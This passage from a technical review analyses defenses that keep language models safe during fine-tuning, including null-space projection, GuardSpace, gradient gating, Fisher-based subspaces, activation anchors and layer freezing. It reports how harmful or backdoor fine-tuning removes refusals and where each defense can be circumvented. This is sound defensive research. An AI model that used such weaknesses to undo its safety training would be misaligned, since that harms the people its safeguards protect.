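SC-LoRA only favors directions that are less active during refusals. A null-space defense is stricter and requires that fine-tuning not change the model's computation on a chosen set of harmful prompts at all. The model should then still refuse any of those prompts it refused before.

Suppose a harmful prompt produces the input x to some layer. An update changes the layer's output by ΔWx. To prevent this, the defender multiplies the update from the right by

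P = I − xxᵀ/‖x‖².

Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², we have Px = x − x = 0, so ΔW·P·x = 0 for any ΔW, including one trained to be as harmful as possible.

Take the harmful input x = (1, 1, 0). Then P has rows (½, −½, 0), (−½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let one row of ΔW, which controls one number in the layer's output, be (4, 2, 3). Without the filter, the update changes that number by 4 + 2 = 6 on the harmful input. The filter turns the row into (1, −1, 3), so the change becomes 1 − 1 = 0. On a useful input (0, 0, 1), the change is 3 with or without the filter.

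A different harmful prompt might produce the input (1, 0, 1), which isn't a multiple of x, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the filtered row still changes the output by 4. The defender can add this input to the calibration set, the inputs used to build P, but then the layer can learn only along the direction (1, −1, −1). The filtered row becomes (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which changes the output on the useful input by ⅓ instead of 3. Adding a third harmful input outside the span of the first two would make P = 0, and the layer couldn't learn anything.

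With many calibration inputs, the defender stacks them as the columns of a matrix X and computes C = XXᵀ. The eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero are orthogonal to every calibration input, and P projects onto the space they span. The projected update then leaves the output unchanged for every linear combination of the calibration inputs. An input outside their span has a component that P keeps, and the update can change the output for that input only through this component.

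The guarantee covers the whole model only if every trained layer obeys the constraint. The first layer then gives its original outputs on a calibrated prompt, so the second layer receives the inputs for which the defender built that layer's projection, and so on through the final layer. If any layer trains without the constraint, the layers after it may receive inputs outside the calibrated span.

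Researchers developed null-space projection for other purposes. Fang and colleagues used it in AlphaEdit, which changes individual facts in a language model by projecting each edit into the null space of knowledge the model should keep. An earlier method from 2021 trained networks on a series of tasks by confining each new task's updates to the null space of inputs from previous tasks. A null-space defense uses harmful prompts, instead of old knowledge, to define the null space.

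### GuardSpace

GuardSpace combines the null-space projection with a special starting point for the adapter. Zhang and colleagues first run harmful prompts through the aligned model to get X and C for each layer. They decompose WC, which emphasizes the parts of W that respond most strongly to those prompts, and use the 128 weakest components to initialize the LoRA matrices B and A. The rest stays frozen. During training, the layer computes

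(W′ + BAP)x, where W′ = W − B₀A₀P,

and B₀ and A₀ are the starting values. Subtracting B₀A₀P ensures that the model behaves as before when training begins.

With GuardSpace, Llama gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time, Qwen 3.2% and Gemma 2.8% after training on the same contaminated math data as in the earlier comparison. Llama's rate stayed below 4% even when a fifth of the training data was harmful, whereas it reached 60% with ordinary LoRA. Math accuracy was 28.0% for Llama, 65.4% for Qwen and 70.2% for Gemma. Gemma's accuracy was about as low as with ordinary LoRA, and mixing safe examples into the training data made Gemma just as safe, with an accuracy of 76.2%.

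The accuracy comparison slightly favors GuardSpace because it used adapters of rank 128, while most other methods used rank 8. The following test on Llama removes one part of GuardSpace at a time, which gives better evidence about what makes it work.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Null-space projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
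| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection provides nearly all of the protection. Adding it to the special starting point reduced unsafe answers from 52.0% to 3.6% and lowered math accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. This separated harm from useful learning much better than the alignment-subspace projections that Ponkshe and colleagues tested. One reason may be that GuardSpace filters input directions, whereas their projections filtered output directions. An update that has no effect on harmful prompts can still change the output in any direction when the input is a math problem.

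The test prompts were different from those used to build the projection, so the protection extends beyond the calibrated inputs. It does require enough calibration prompts. With 120, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, but with more than about 220 the rate settled at 4% to 6%. The source of the prompts made little difference. The test covered only ordinary contaminated data and did not include an adaptive attacker who looks for harmful prompts outside the calibrated span.

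The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the results might suggest. GuardSpace calibrates on harmful prompts without their answers, so for those prompts the constraint fixes only the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Each token of the reply then produces new activations, which may lie outside the calibrated span. If the model still completes its refusal, it does so because those activations resemble the calibrated ones or because a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue.

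The null space could also disappear, because 4,096 linearly independent activations are enough to eliminate it in a model with 4,096 dimensions per layer. The main experiments used 520 calibration prompts, so an average of eight tokens per prompt could be enough. Zhang and colleagues define the null space by eigenvalues of exactly zero, but a working implementation presumably has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero. In that case, even the guarantee for calibrated prompts is only approximate, and small errors could accumulate across layers.

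### Learning only what legitimate adapters can express

All of these methods need some description of safety, whether from an aligned model or from harmful prompts. *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express* (2026) describes legitimate learning instead. It uses 196 public adapters to define a subspace and trains only 128 coordinates within it. In general form, such an update is

ΔW = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z₁₂₈D₁₂₈,

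where the matrices D are fixed and come from the pool of adapters, and training adjusts only the numbers z. A provider has to run the training for this to work as a defense.

This approach is attractive because the defender doesn't need to know what harm looks like. A backdoor, a persona shift and a safety removal could all fail because no combination of legitimate adapters produces them. Kaushik and colleagues' shared subspace represented unseen adapters well, which gives some reason to think useful learning would survive.

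But even legitimate adapters can make a model less safe. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on harmless dialogue summaries greatly increased compliance with harmful requests. A pool with such adapters contains a direction that weakens refusals, and an attacker could move along it. A public pool might also include deliberately poisoned adapters.

The small number of coordinates could protect the model regardless of where they come from. Adjusting only 128 numbers may not be enough to teach an arbitrary trigger and response. Yet Aghajanyan and colleagues found that a few hundred random directions were enough for some ordinary tasks, so 128 well-chosen ones might be enough for some harmful behaviors. One could test this explanation by training the same harmful and harmless tasks in a random subspace with 128 coordinates. If harmful training failed equally often there, the small number of coordinates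 would explain the protection better than the choice of adapters.

### Blocking the training signal

GuardSpace and the adapter subspace both assume that the provider controls the training. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to extend null-space protection to models whose weights users can download and train. They try to stop harmful examples from producing updates in the first place, rather than filtering the updates.

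Their method adds two fixed layers after the model's last Transformer layer. The first, which they call a cubic layer, takes a row of activations h and outputs

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h.

Here W is not a weight matrix of the original model but a projection onto the null space of the activations from a set of harmful examples. The number hWhᵀ is the squared length of the part of h in that null space, so the layer keeps the direction of h and changes only its length. If G is the gradient arriving from the layers above, the gradient that passes down is

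2(Ghᵀ)hW + (hWhᵀ)G.

Both terms contain hW, which is zero for the harmful examples used to build W, so no training signal from those examples would reach the rest of the model.

A second layer, the inverse adapter, restores the original activations so that the model still works. For instance, if W keeps only the second of two coordinates and h = (3, 2), then hWhᵀ is 4 and the cubic layer outputs (12, 8). The inverse adapter computes the same product with (12, 8) in place of h, which gives 64, and divides (12, 8) by the cube root of 64, which is 4, to recover (3, 2).

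The inverse adapter also undoes the blocking. Wherever it works, the two layers together return their input, so the small gradient of the cubic layer and the large gradient of the inverse cancel, and the overall gradient passes through unchanged. In practice, the protection must therefore come from a separate part of the method, a gate that sets the gradient to zero whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ falls below a threshold. The null space helps determine which examples the gate blocks.

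The defense therefore depends on the gate staying in place. Huang and colleagues assume a "partially protected" release in which users can train most of the weights but can't delete, bypass, replace or retrain the safety component. They also limit the attacker to ordinary supervised fine-tuning with about 100 harmful examples and one 80 GB GPU. These assumptions exclude the attacks that matter most for a fully open model. They suggest merging the gate with neighboring layers to make it harder to remove, but describe this only as a preliminary idea.

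Within these limits, the gate prevented any reported increase in attack success rate. Harmful fine-tuning on examples from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, raised the rate for an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B from 1% to 74%. With the gate, it stayed at 1%. The rate was also unchanged for the other two datasets and for Qwen3 14B. However, the defender already had the attacker's examples, so the threshold was set high enough to block all of them. This made every gradient zero, so neither the weights nor the success rate could change. The experiment confirms that the gate works as designed, but it doesn't test the gate on unfamiliar harmful data.

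The gate blocked everything harmful, but it also blocked some safe examples. On BeaverTails, where safe and unsafe examples are harder to tell apart, only 79% of the safe examples passed in Qwen and 69% in Llama. On the other two datasets, all the safe examples passed.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact null space disappears as harmful examples accumulate. They added examples one at a time and recorded the largest number that still left a common null space.

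| Harmful examples from | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 91 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | 45 | 35 |
| HarmBench | 14 | 13 |

These numbers are small for a defense that has to anticipate many kinds of harm. A defender needs varied examples for good coverage, but more varied examples use up the space faster. The practical version of the method therefore uses the directions in which harmful activations are weakest, even if they aren't zero. On BeaverTails with Qwen, a space built from about 200 examples let all safe examples pass and blocked 95% of the harmful ones. With 500 examples, the share of safe examples that passed fell to just over 60%.

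The gate's threshold can also become miscalibrated as the model's weights change. The researchers fixed the threshold and continued training Qwen on harmless data unlike the calibration data. The gate still blocked every harmful example at a low learning rate but blocked none at the highest rate they tried.

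## Does the protected subspace stay the same during training?

Most projection defenses could go out of date in the same way as that gate, because they choose which directions to protect before fine-tuning starts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a filter that the defender computes once from the aligned model and applies throughout training. If the directions that matter to safety change during that time, such a filter could protect the wrong ones.

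### Fisher information

To find out whether the directions have moved, researchers need a way to identify them at any point in training. Many use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters a model's answers. If the model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), the matrix is

F = average of ggᵀ, where g = ∇ log π(y|x).

The average covers a set of prompts and the model's own answers to them. After a small weight change Δθ, the distribution of answers has moved by about

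½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the sharpness along its direction. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, a step of 0.1 changes the answers by 0.5 along the first direction and by 0.005 along the second. If the prompts are harmful requests that the model refuses, the sharpest directions are the natural ones to protect.

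As with intrinsic dimension, each of these directions can change every weight at once, so a few large eigenvalues don't imply that harmful updates are low-rank.

### How training could curve toward sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use Fisher information to explain why harmless fine-tuning so often weakens safety. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, an unrelated update should almost miss them. They argue that it does at first, but that training then bends toward them. Their argument requires three conditions:

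- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few directions hold nearly all of the sharpness, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns toward those directions, with a strength of at least γ.

The theorem describes gradient flow, an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps. Time t then corresponds roughly to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, the weights have moved by

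θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + …,

where g is now the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The first term barely touches the sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term can point straight at them, so the drift grows with t². Because the safety loss depends on the square of the drift, it grows with t⁴, and Springer and colleagues put it at no less than the order of λγ²t⁴. (Their formal definition of γ already includes the sharpness, so λ doesn't need to appear separately.)

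An example with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy and the safety loss 50y², and start at (0, 0). The gradient there is (−1, 0), so training first moves along x, which doesn't change the safety loss. But as x grows, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss because of the −xy term. After time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴. It is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2.

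Doubling the training time thus multiplies the loss by 16, and tripling it by 81. Springer and colleagues suggest this is why safety can seem to collapse suddenly. If the first gradient does have a sizable component along the sensitive directions, the drift grows with t and the loss with t², so doubling the time multiplies the loss by only four.

### Does the theorem defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and similar filters protect a model only temporarily. However, the theorem is about unfiltered training. A defense that projects every step removes the sensitive part of each one, including whatever part the curvature adds. In the example, y stays at exactly 0 however long training lasts. (The filter has to act on the step that the optimizer actually takes. Common optimizers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which can put back some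 of what a filter removed.)

The theorem is a greater concern for defenses that control only the start of training, such as SC-LoRA, which chooses the adapter's initial subspace but lets the adapter leave that subspace later. A defense that applies a projection at every step can fail only if the sensitive directions change.

Suppose the safety loss is 50(y − x²)² instead, which is zero along the curve y = x². At the start the sensitive direction is still y, so a fixed filter keeps y at 0 while x increases. This moves the model off the curve, and the loss reaches 1.28 when x = 0.4. If the defender re-estimates the sensitive direction at x = 0.2 and filters along the new one, the final loss is 0.32. With five evenly spaced estimates, including the first, it is about 0.05. In this example, n evenly spaced estimates reduce the loss by a factor of n².

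In an appendix, Springer and colleagues prove only an upper limit on how fast the sensitive subspace can rotate. To show that a fixed filter must fail, they would need a lower limit and a proof that the rotation exposes the filtered path to harm. They instead treat rotation as a correction that could reduce the drift of unfiltered training, and their result holds only if the curvature coupling is stronger than this correction.

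Rotation also casts doubt on the claim that safety loss is inevitable. If the valley floor follows y = x²/2, unfiltered training stays very close to it and loses almost no safety, even though all three conditions hold. A fixed filter would do worse here than no filter. The main proof doesn't rule out such cases because its error term is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The extra requirement in the appendix would exclude this example, but nobody has measured whether real models meet it.

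### What the experiments test

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues test whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank and whether a score based on it can identify harmful fine-tunes. Their experiments don't test the fourth-power law. Doing so would require measuring safety at many points during training and checking how fast the loss grows.

For the first test, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fall steeply. But a Fisher matrix built from 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the examples are about, so the test needs a control.

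*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with answers to science questions. The top eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured sharpness for refusals and 27% for science answers, and the top five accounted for 66% and 52%. Sharpness was more concentrated for refusals, but not dramatically. Some of the difference may come from refusals opening with the same words, as Labunets suggested for activations.

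The second test uses an overlap score, zᵀFz, where z is the compressed weight update. This score estimates how much the update changes the model's safe answers, and it is different from the subspace overlap defined earlier. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
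|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions with gradients like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
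| 100 harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Other researchers use the two bad-advice datasets to produce emergent misalignment. Under full fine-tuning, these datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the summaries, random instructions and math problems scored much lower. This is some evidence that persona shifts and safety removal both rely on weight directions that useful training uses less.

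The score also depends on the size of the update. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so bad data might score higher simply because it changes the weights more. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would remove this effect.

The score also fails to predict some harm. Springer and colleagues name one exception, the specially selected instructions, whose scores weren't clearly different from those of harmless data. But the math problems also raised Qwen's harm rating to 3.42, not far below the rating for bad medical advice, even though their overlap was lower. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't cover.

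They recommend the score for assessing risk in advance, but calculating it requires the finished weight update, so it can't predict the result of training that hasn't happened yet. It could replace a safety test after training. Two results in the table also conflict with their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Llama's rating was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or math.

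### Indirect evidence about drift

Guo and colleagues tested a condition close to initial orthogonality. From a large set of harmless instructions, they chose the 100 whose gradients least resembled a harmful gradient. Training on these raised the attack success rate of a safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from zero to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random instructions. Selecting data by its initial gradient therefore reduced the loss of safety but didn't come close to preventing it. Curvature could explain the remaining loss, although the selected gradients may not have been orthogonal to the safety directions initially.

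Their longer runs also show that any fourth-power phase would have to be brief. In another safety-tuned version of Llama, 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from zero to 59.6%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 67.6%. If the fourth-power law still applied, fifty times as much training would multiply the safety loss by more than six million. Attack success and KL divergence are different measures, but most of the damage had clearly happened within the first 100 examples.

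In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked how far its weights drifted toward those of models trained on harmful data. The drift was fast at first and slower later, whereas drift that grew with t² would start slowly and speed up. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast phase, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed.

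The early movement looks more like the case where the first gradient already has a component along the sensitive directions. But the reference directions in this experiment came from supervised fine-tuning on harmful data and weren't Fisher directions, so some of the movement toward them could reflect what all supervised fine-tuning has in common.

### How fast do the safety directions change?

In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the change more directly. They had models answer harmful prompts, scored the answers with a safety classifier, and computed the gradient of that score for each weight matrix. They kept each gradient's 32 strongest components and repeated the measurement after further training. They call the cosine between the old and new versions "retention", which is 1 if nothing has changed.

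The experiments covered four models, with 7 to 30 billion weights, on four harmless tasks. In all 16 combinations, retention stayed above 0.8 for at least 16 training steps, then continued to decline. At 0.8, the old gradient accounts for 64% of the new one's energy, so a filter based on the old gradient would still be useful but would become less accurate as training continued.

Retention can also fall when the subspace hasn't moved. Suppose a gradient has singular values of 3 and 1 along two directions, and later has 1 and 3 along the same two. Its retention is 0.6, although both versions span the same subspace. Estimates from a limited number of prompts are also noisy, so a useful baseline would be the retention between two estimates from an unchanged model.

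In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues measured how sharpness varies across layers. Safety training had reduced the top Fisher eigenvalue for refusals by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one MLP matrix of the final layer, while many middle layers became even flatter. For science questions, the increase in the final layer was only 1.2-fold.

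These figures don't show that the protected directions changed, because a direction can become sharper without rotating. The figures still matter to a defender who protects only the directions that are sharpest at the start, since others could become important later.

The increase may also be a result of lost safety rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues measured gradients on refusals, which grow as a model becomes less likely to refuse. In a model that either refuses, with probability p, or complies, the squared gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing is (1 − p)². A fall in p from 99% to about 96.7% would be enough to increase the squared gradient 11-fold.

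They also copied the final layer's activations at the start of the reply from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the model's next word, so this result doesn't establish that the final layer caused the problem.

### Does re-estimation solve the problem?

*ASCENT* re-estimates the safety gradient every 16 steps. Each time, it also pushes the weights a short distance in the direction that should increase safety. Between these pushes, it filters the task updates according to their sign. For each safety component with output direction uᵢ and input direction vᵢ, it computes

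cᵢ = uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ.

A positive value means the update should improve safety, so the filter leaves that component unchanged. It shrinks negative components, but by at most half at the settings used. This avoids a weakness of ordinary projection, which treats an update and its reverse the same way.

In the two models for which Qi and colleagues report full figures, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average attack success rate of 32.2%. One initial push toward safety and a fixed filter reduced it to 12.0%, and re-estimating the directions during training reduced it to about 7.8%. So most of the reduction came without tracking changes in the subspace. The last four points may not come from better directions, because each new estimate came with another push toward safety. Repeating the original push on the same schedule, with the filter still fixed, would separate the two effects.

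The same uncertainty affects their comparison of different intervals. The table gives averages over four models trained on math problems.

| Steps between estimates | Attack success rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 90.9% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 91.6% |
| 16 | 7.3% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 92.1% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 92.1% |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *SafeAnchor*. They trained Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and code in turn, projecting each task gradient away from a Fisher-based safety subspace. After each domain, they estimated the subspace again and merged the new directions with the old ones. Ordinary LoRA training lowered the model's safety score from 91.4 to 43.6. *SafeAnchor* kept it at 85.2, or at 80.1 if the subspace stayed fixed. Re-estimation accounted for about five of the 42 points that the full method saved.

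Even this gain might not mean that the safety directions moved in the full weights. *SafeAnchor* defines its subspace in terms of the LoRA matrices B and A, and the effect of changing A depends on the current value of B. A fixed set of LoRA directions can therefore become outdated simply because the adapter changed.

Repeatedly estimating and using the subspace takes a moderate amount of extra compute for a provider that runs the training. *SafeAnchor* takes about 12.4 minutes to estimate the subspace for each domain, or roughly 8% of the total time for three domains, and its projection makes each training step 17.8% slower. *ASCENT* uses 50 harmful prompts per estimate, or 250 over a run of 80 steps, compared with 5,120 training examples. Each prompt takes more compute than a training example because the model must write an answer and the method must also compute gradients through the safety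 classifier. Fewer prompts might be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient of one refusal closely resembled that of a whole set.

The protected subspace may also grow as the defender adds new directions to old ones, which would leave less room for learning. *SafeAnchor* acknowledges this risk but reports no sign of it in a sequence of five domains.

Re-estimating the subspace often answers much of the objection in principle, because it limits how far the weights can move before the filter is updated. It doesn't undo the damage done between estimates, so both methods also include a step that restores safety. It is less clear how often a defender would need to re-estimate. *ASCENT* used a learning rate 80 times lower than *SafeAnchor* did, so the safe interval, 16 steps in its experiments, could be much shorter in other training runs. Both teams also fine-tuned only on harmless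 data, so their results don't show how quickly the directions would change if a customer designed a training file to move them.

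## Can fine-tuning cause the same harm outside the protected subspace?

Even if the protected directions never changed, blocking them would prevent the harm only if fine-tuning couldn't cause it through other directions. In most of the experiments below, the harm still appeared when researchers restricted training, although some of these experiments are weaker evidence about subspaces than they first seem.

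### Limits on distance and drift

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) first examined defenses that limit how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples while penalizing the distance between its weights and those of the aligned model. Between two points in training, this distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of malicious questions that received harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Training on movie-review classification without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. A limit loose enough to allow this harmless training would therefore also allow the harmful training.

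Limiting how far activations drift worked no better. The drift stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%, and harmless training again caused more drift.

These results show that a model can become harmful without changing much. They don't test whether it has to change in particular directions, because a limit on distance still allows movement in any direction. Even at the limit, the weights can keep changing as long as they get no further from their starting point.

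### Eight random directions

In another *Safety Anchor* experiment, Lu and colleagues did restrict the direction of the updates. They gave each weight matrix an update of the form baᵀ, where a is a fixed random input direction and training adjusts only the output vector b. They tried eight random choices of a. Each resulting model gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time, and the cosine between any two of the updates was below 0.01.

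Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, so a defense that blocks a few of them can't succeed. The trials are good evidence against a small subspace that contains all harmful updates, which the research on intrinsic dimension had already made unlikely. But the low cosines add almost nothing, because the design of the experiment guaranteed them. The inner product of two such updates, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, is

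⟨b₁a₁ᵀ, b₂a₂ᵀ⟩ = (b₁·b₂)(a₁·a₂).

If a₁ and a₂ are nearly perpendicular, the product is close to zero whatever b₁ and b₂ are. For example, let b₁ and b₂ both be (1, 0), a₁ be (1, 0), and a₂ be (0, 1). The first update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their cosine is zero, but both change the output only along (1, 0), so a filter that blocked this direction would remove both.

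Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If the signs are random, averaging the cosine over the 224 matrices that LoRA can adapt in this model would reduce it to roughly 0.001. The eight updates could therefore have had identical output directions in every matrix and still passed the test for being nearly orthogonal.

The trials don't rule out that the harm requires a particular input direction either. Suppose the harm depends on responding to an input direction f. A typical random a has a component of about 1/64 along f, and training can make up for this by making b 64 times longer. The update would look almost unrelated to f, but a filter that removed f from its input side would disable it. Lu and colleagues would have had to run the trials with such a filter to find out whether training could succeed some other way.

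Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that some choice of b always reduces the harmful training loss. The gradient with respect to b is Ga, where G is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weight matrix. Ga is zero only if a lies in the null space of G, which has probability zero for a random a. The proof is correct, but the reduction could be tiny, and the same argument applies to any training objective. They accept that the proof doesn't guarantee success and rely on the eight trials to show it.

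### Could the output directions be the same?

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to expect the eight b vectors to resemble one another. The paper found that the LoRA matrix A selects features of the input, and the matrix B uses them to produce the output. A random, untrained A works nearly as well as a trained one, but a random B doesn't.

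They also trained RoBERTa-Large several times from different random starting points. The B matrices were similar between runs on the same task and dissimilar between runs on different tasks. The similarity of the A matrices depended on whether they started from the same random values, and hardly at all on the task.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose a layer's inputs on harmful prompts are all multiples of one vector f. On the input f, the update baᵀ changes the output by (a·f)b. If two trials with different a vectors produce the same change, then (a₁·f)b₁ = (a₂·f)b₂, so b₁ and b₂ must lie along the same line. Real inputs vary more, but activations in language models often share a large common component, so an update with a random a may mostly add roughly the same multiple of b to every output.

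Lu and colleagues did not compare the b vectors with one another. The comparison would be easy, since the overlap measure in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* reduces to a squared cosine when each update has only one output direction. The comparison would need a benign control with the same eight a vectors. If the harmful updates shared a direction that the benign updates did not, the next step would be to block that direction and train again.

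Existing evidence suggests that persona shifts don't require a particular output subspace. Nadaf blocked two candidate subspaces, one built from activations and one from actual weight updates, but neither block prevented misalignment. The eight trials on safety removal don't settle whether it requires one.

### Anchoring the final activations

Lu and colleagues' own defense controls the activations in the last layer, just before the model chooses a token, and doesn't restrict the weights. The score of each token t is h·wₜ, where h is the final activation and wₜ is a fixed vector for that token. No matter how training changes the earlier layers, the model can only produce a token if h gives it a high enough score.

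This is a genuine case of necessity, but not of specificity, because useful answers are made of the same tokens as harmful ones. The defense therefore has to tie the constraint to particular prompts. The provider chooses a few harmful requests, called safety anchors, and records the aligned model's final activation h₀ on each. Fine-tuning then minimizes

task loss + λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖²,

where the average covers the anchors and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Lu and colleagues call this Safety Bottleneck Regularization.

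They compared it with four other defenses. DeepAlign constrains the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, Lisa limits how far the weights move from their aligned values, Vaccine prepares a model to resist drift in its activations, and Booster weakens harmful gradient directions. The first two columns are averages over four tasks with 10% harmful data. The last two are for training on movie reviews, the third column with 30% harmful data and the fourth with a backdoor that makes the model comply when a trigger is present.

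| Defense | Harmful answers | Task performance | Harmful answers, 30% harmful data | Harmful answers, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 78.1% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| DeepAlign | 25.1% | 76.0% | 33.3% | 16.9% |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5% | 60.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaccine | 62.5% | 73.3% | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Booster | 62.3% | 73.7% | 67.3% | 63.2% |
| Safety anchors | 5.7% | 78.2% | 7.3% | 4.7% |

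The defense remained effective through 50 passes over the data. Eight anchors added only about 7% to the training time, and even one anchor reduced harmful answers to about 6%. The evidence covers backdoors as well as fine-tuning that openly removes safety behavior.

The effect depended on which layer was constrained. With the same constraint on an intermediate layer, the rate of harmful answers stayed above 50%, falling only from 76.8% at layer 2 to 55.9% at layer 30. At layer 32, the last one, it was 5.8%. When an intermediate layer was constrained, training evidently used the later layers to produce harmful answers anyway.

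Lu and colleagues say a single anchor works because harmful requests cluster together in the final layer. The requests' average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts were movie reviews, which differ from the anchor in many ways besides being harmless. Innocent questions about explosives or medication might lie much closer, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often the defended model refuses them.

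Like GuardSpace's constraint, the anchor directly controls only the first token of the reply. The attackers in these tests varied the amount of harmful data, the training length and whether they used a trigger, but none knew about the defense.

### A persona shift that comes back

Research on persona shifts tests more directly whether harm requires a particular subspace, although in activations rather than weight updates. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in one middle layer that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then trained the original model again, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction.

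Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Across six datasets, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, and the models still learned the narrow behavior almost as well as without it. Penalizing random features didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that different persona shifts share features and that ordinary training relies on them.

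But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the later layers, so it didn't require those layers to learn to work around the blocked one. Replacing the blocked layer's activations with the original model's as the model wrote its answer removed the misalignment again. The harmful signal was therefore present in that layer, apparently in directions that the 20 features didn't cover.

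A new search of the same layer found more features that could control misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate consistently lower. So the original features weren't necessary, but a larger set might come closer to being necessary. However, a defender has no obvious way to tell when the set is complete. A penalty also only discourages movement along the features, so some of the misalignment could have returned through the penalized features.

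### Freezing the layers that control refusal

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough tests for safety removal in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They studied six aligned models from four families and first looked for where harmful fine-tuning does its damage. They ran the aligned and damaged versions of a model on the same text and replaced the damaged version's activations at one layer with the aligned version's. This made no difference at early layers but restored refusals at later ones. The transition took only a few layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it came at around layer 15 of 32.

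The obvious defense is to freeze every layer up to that point. Freezing a matrix blocks every direction of its update, so it is the strongest possible projection. If freezing fails, the cause can't be a poor choice of directions within those layers. Lee and colleagues froze the layers and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The ranges below cover three runs, and a separate safety classifier judged which answers were unsafe.

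| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after training, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
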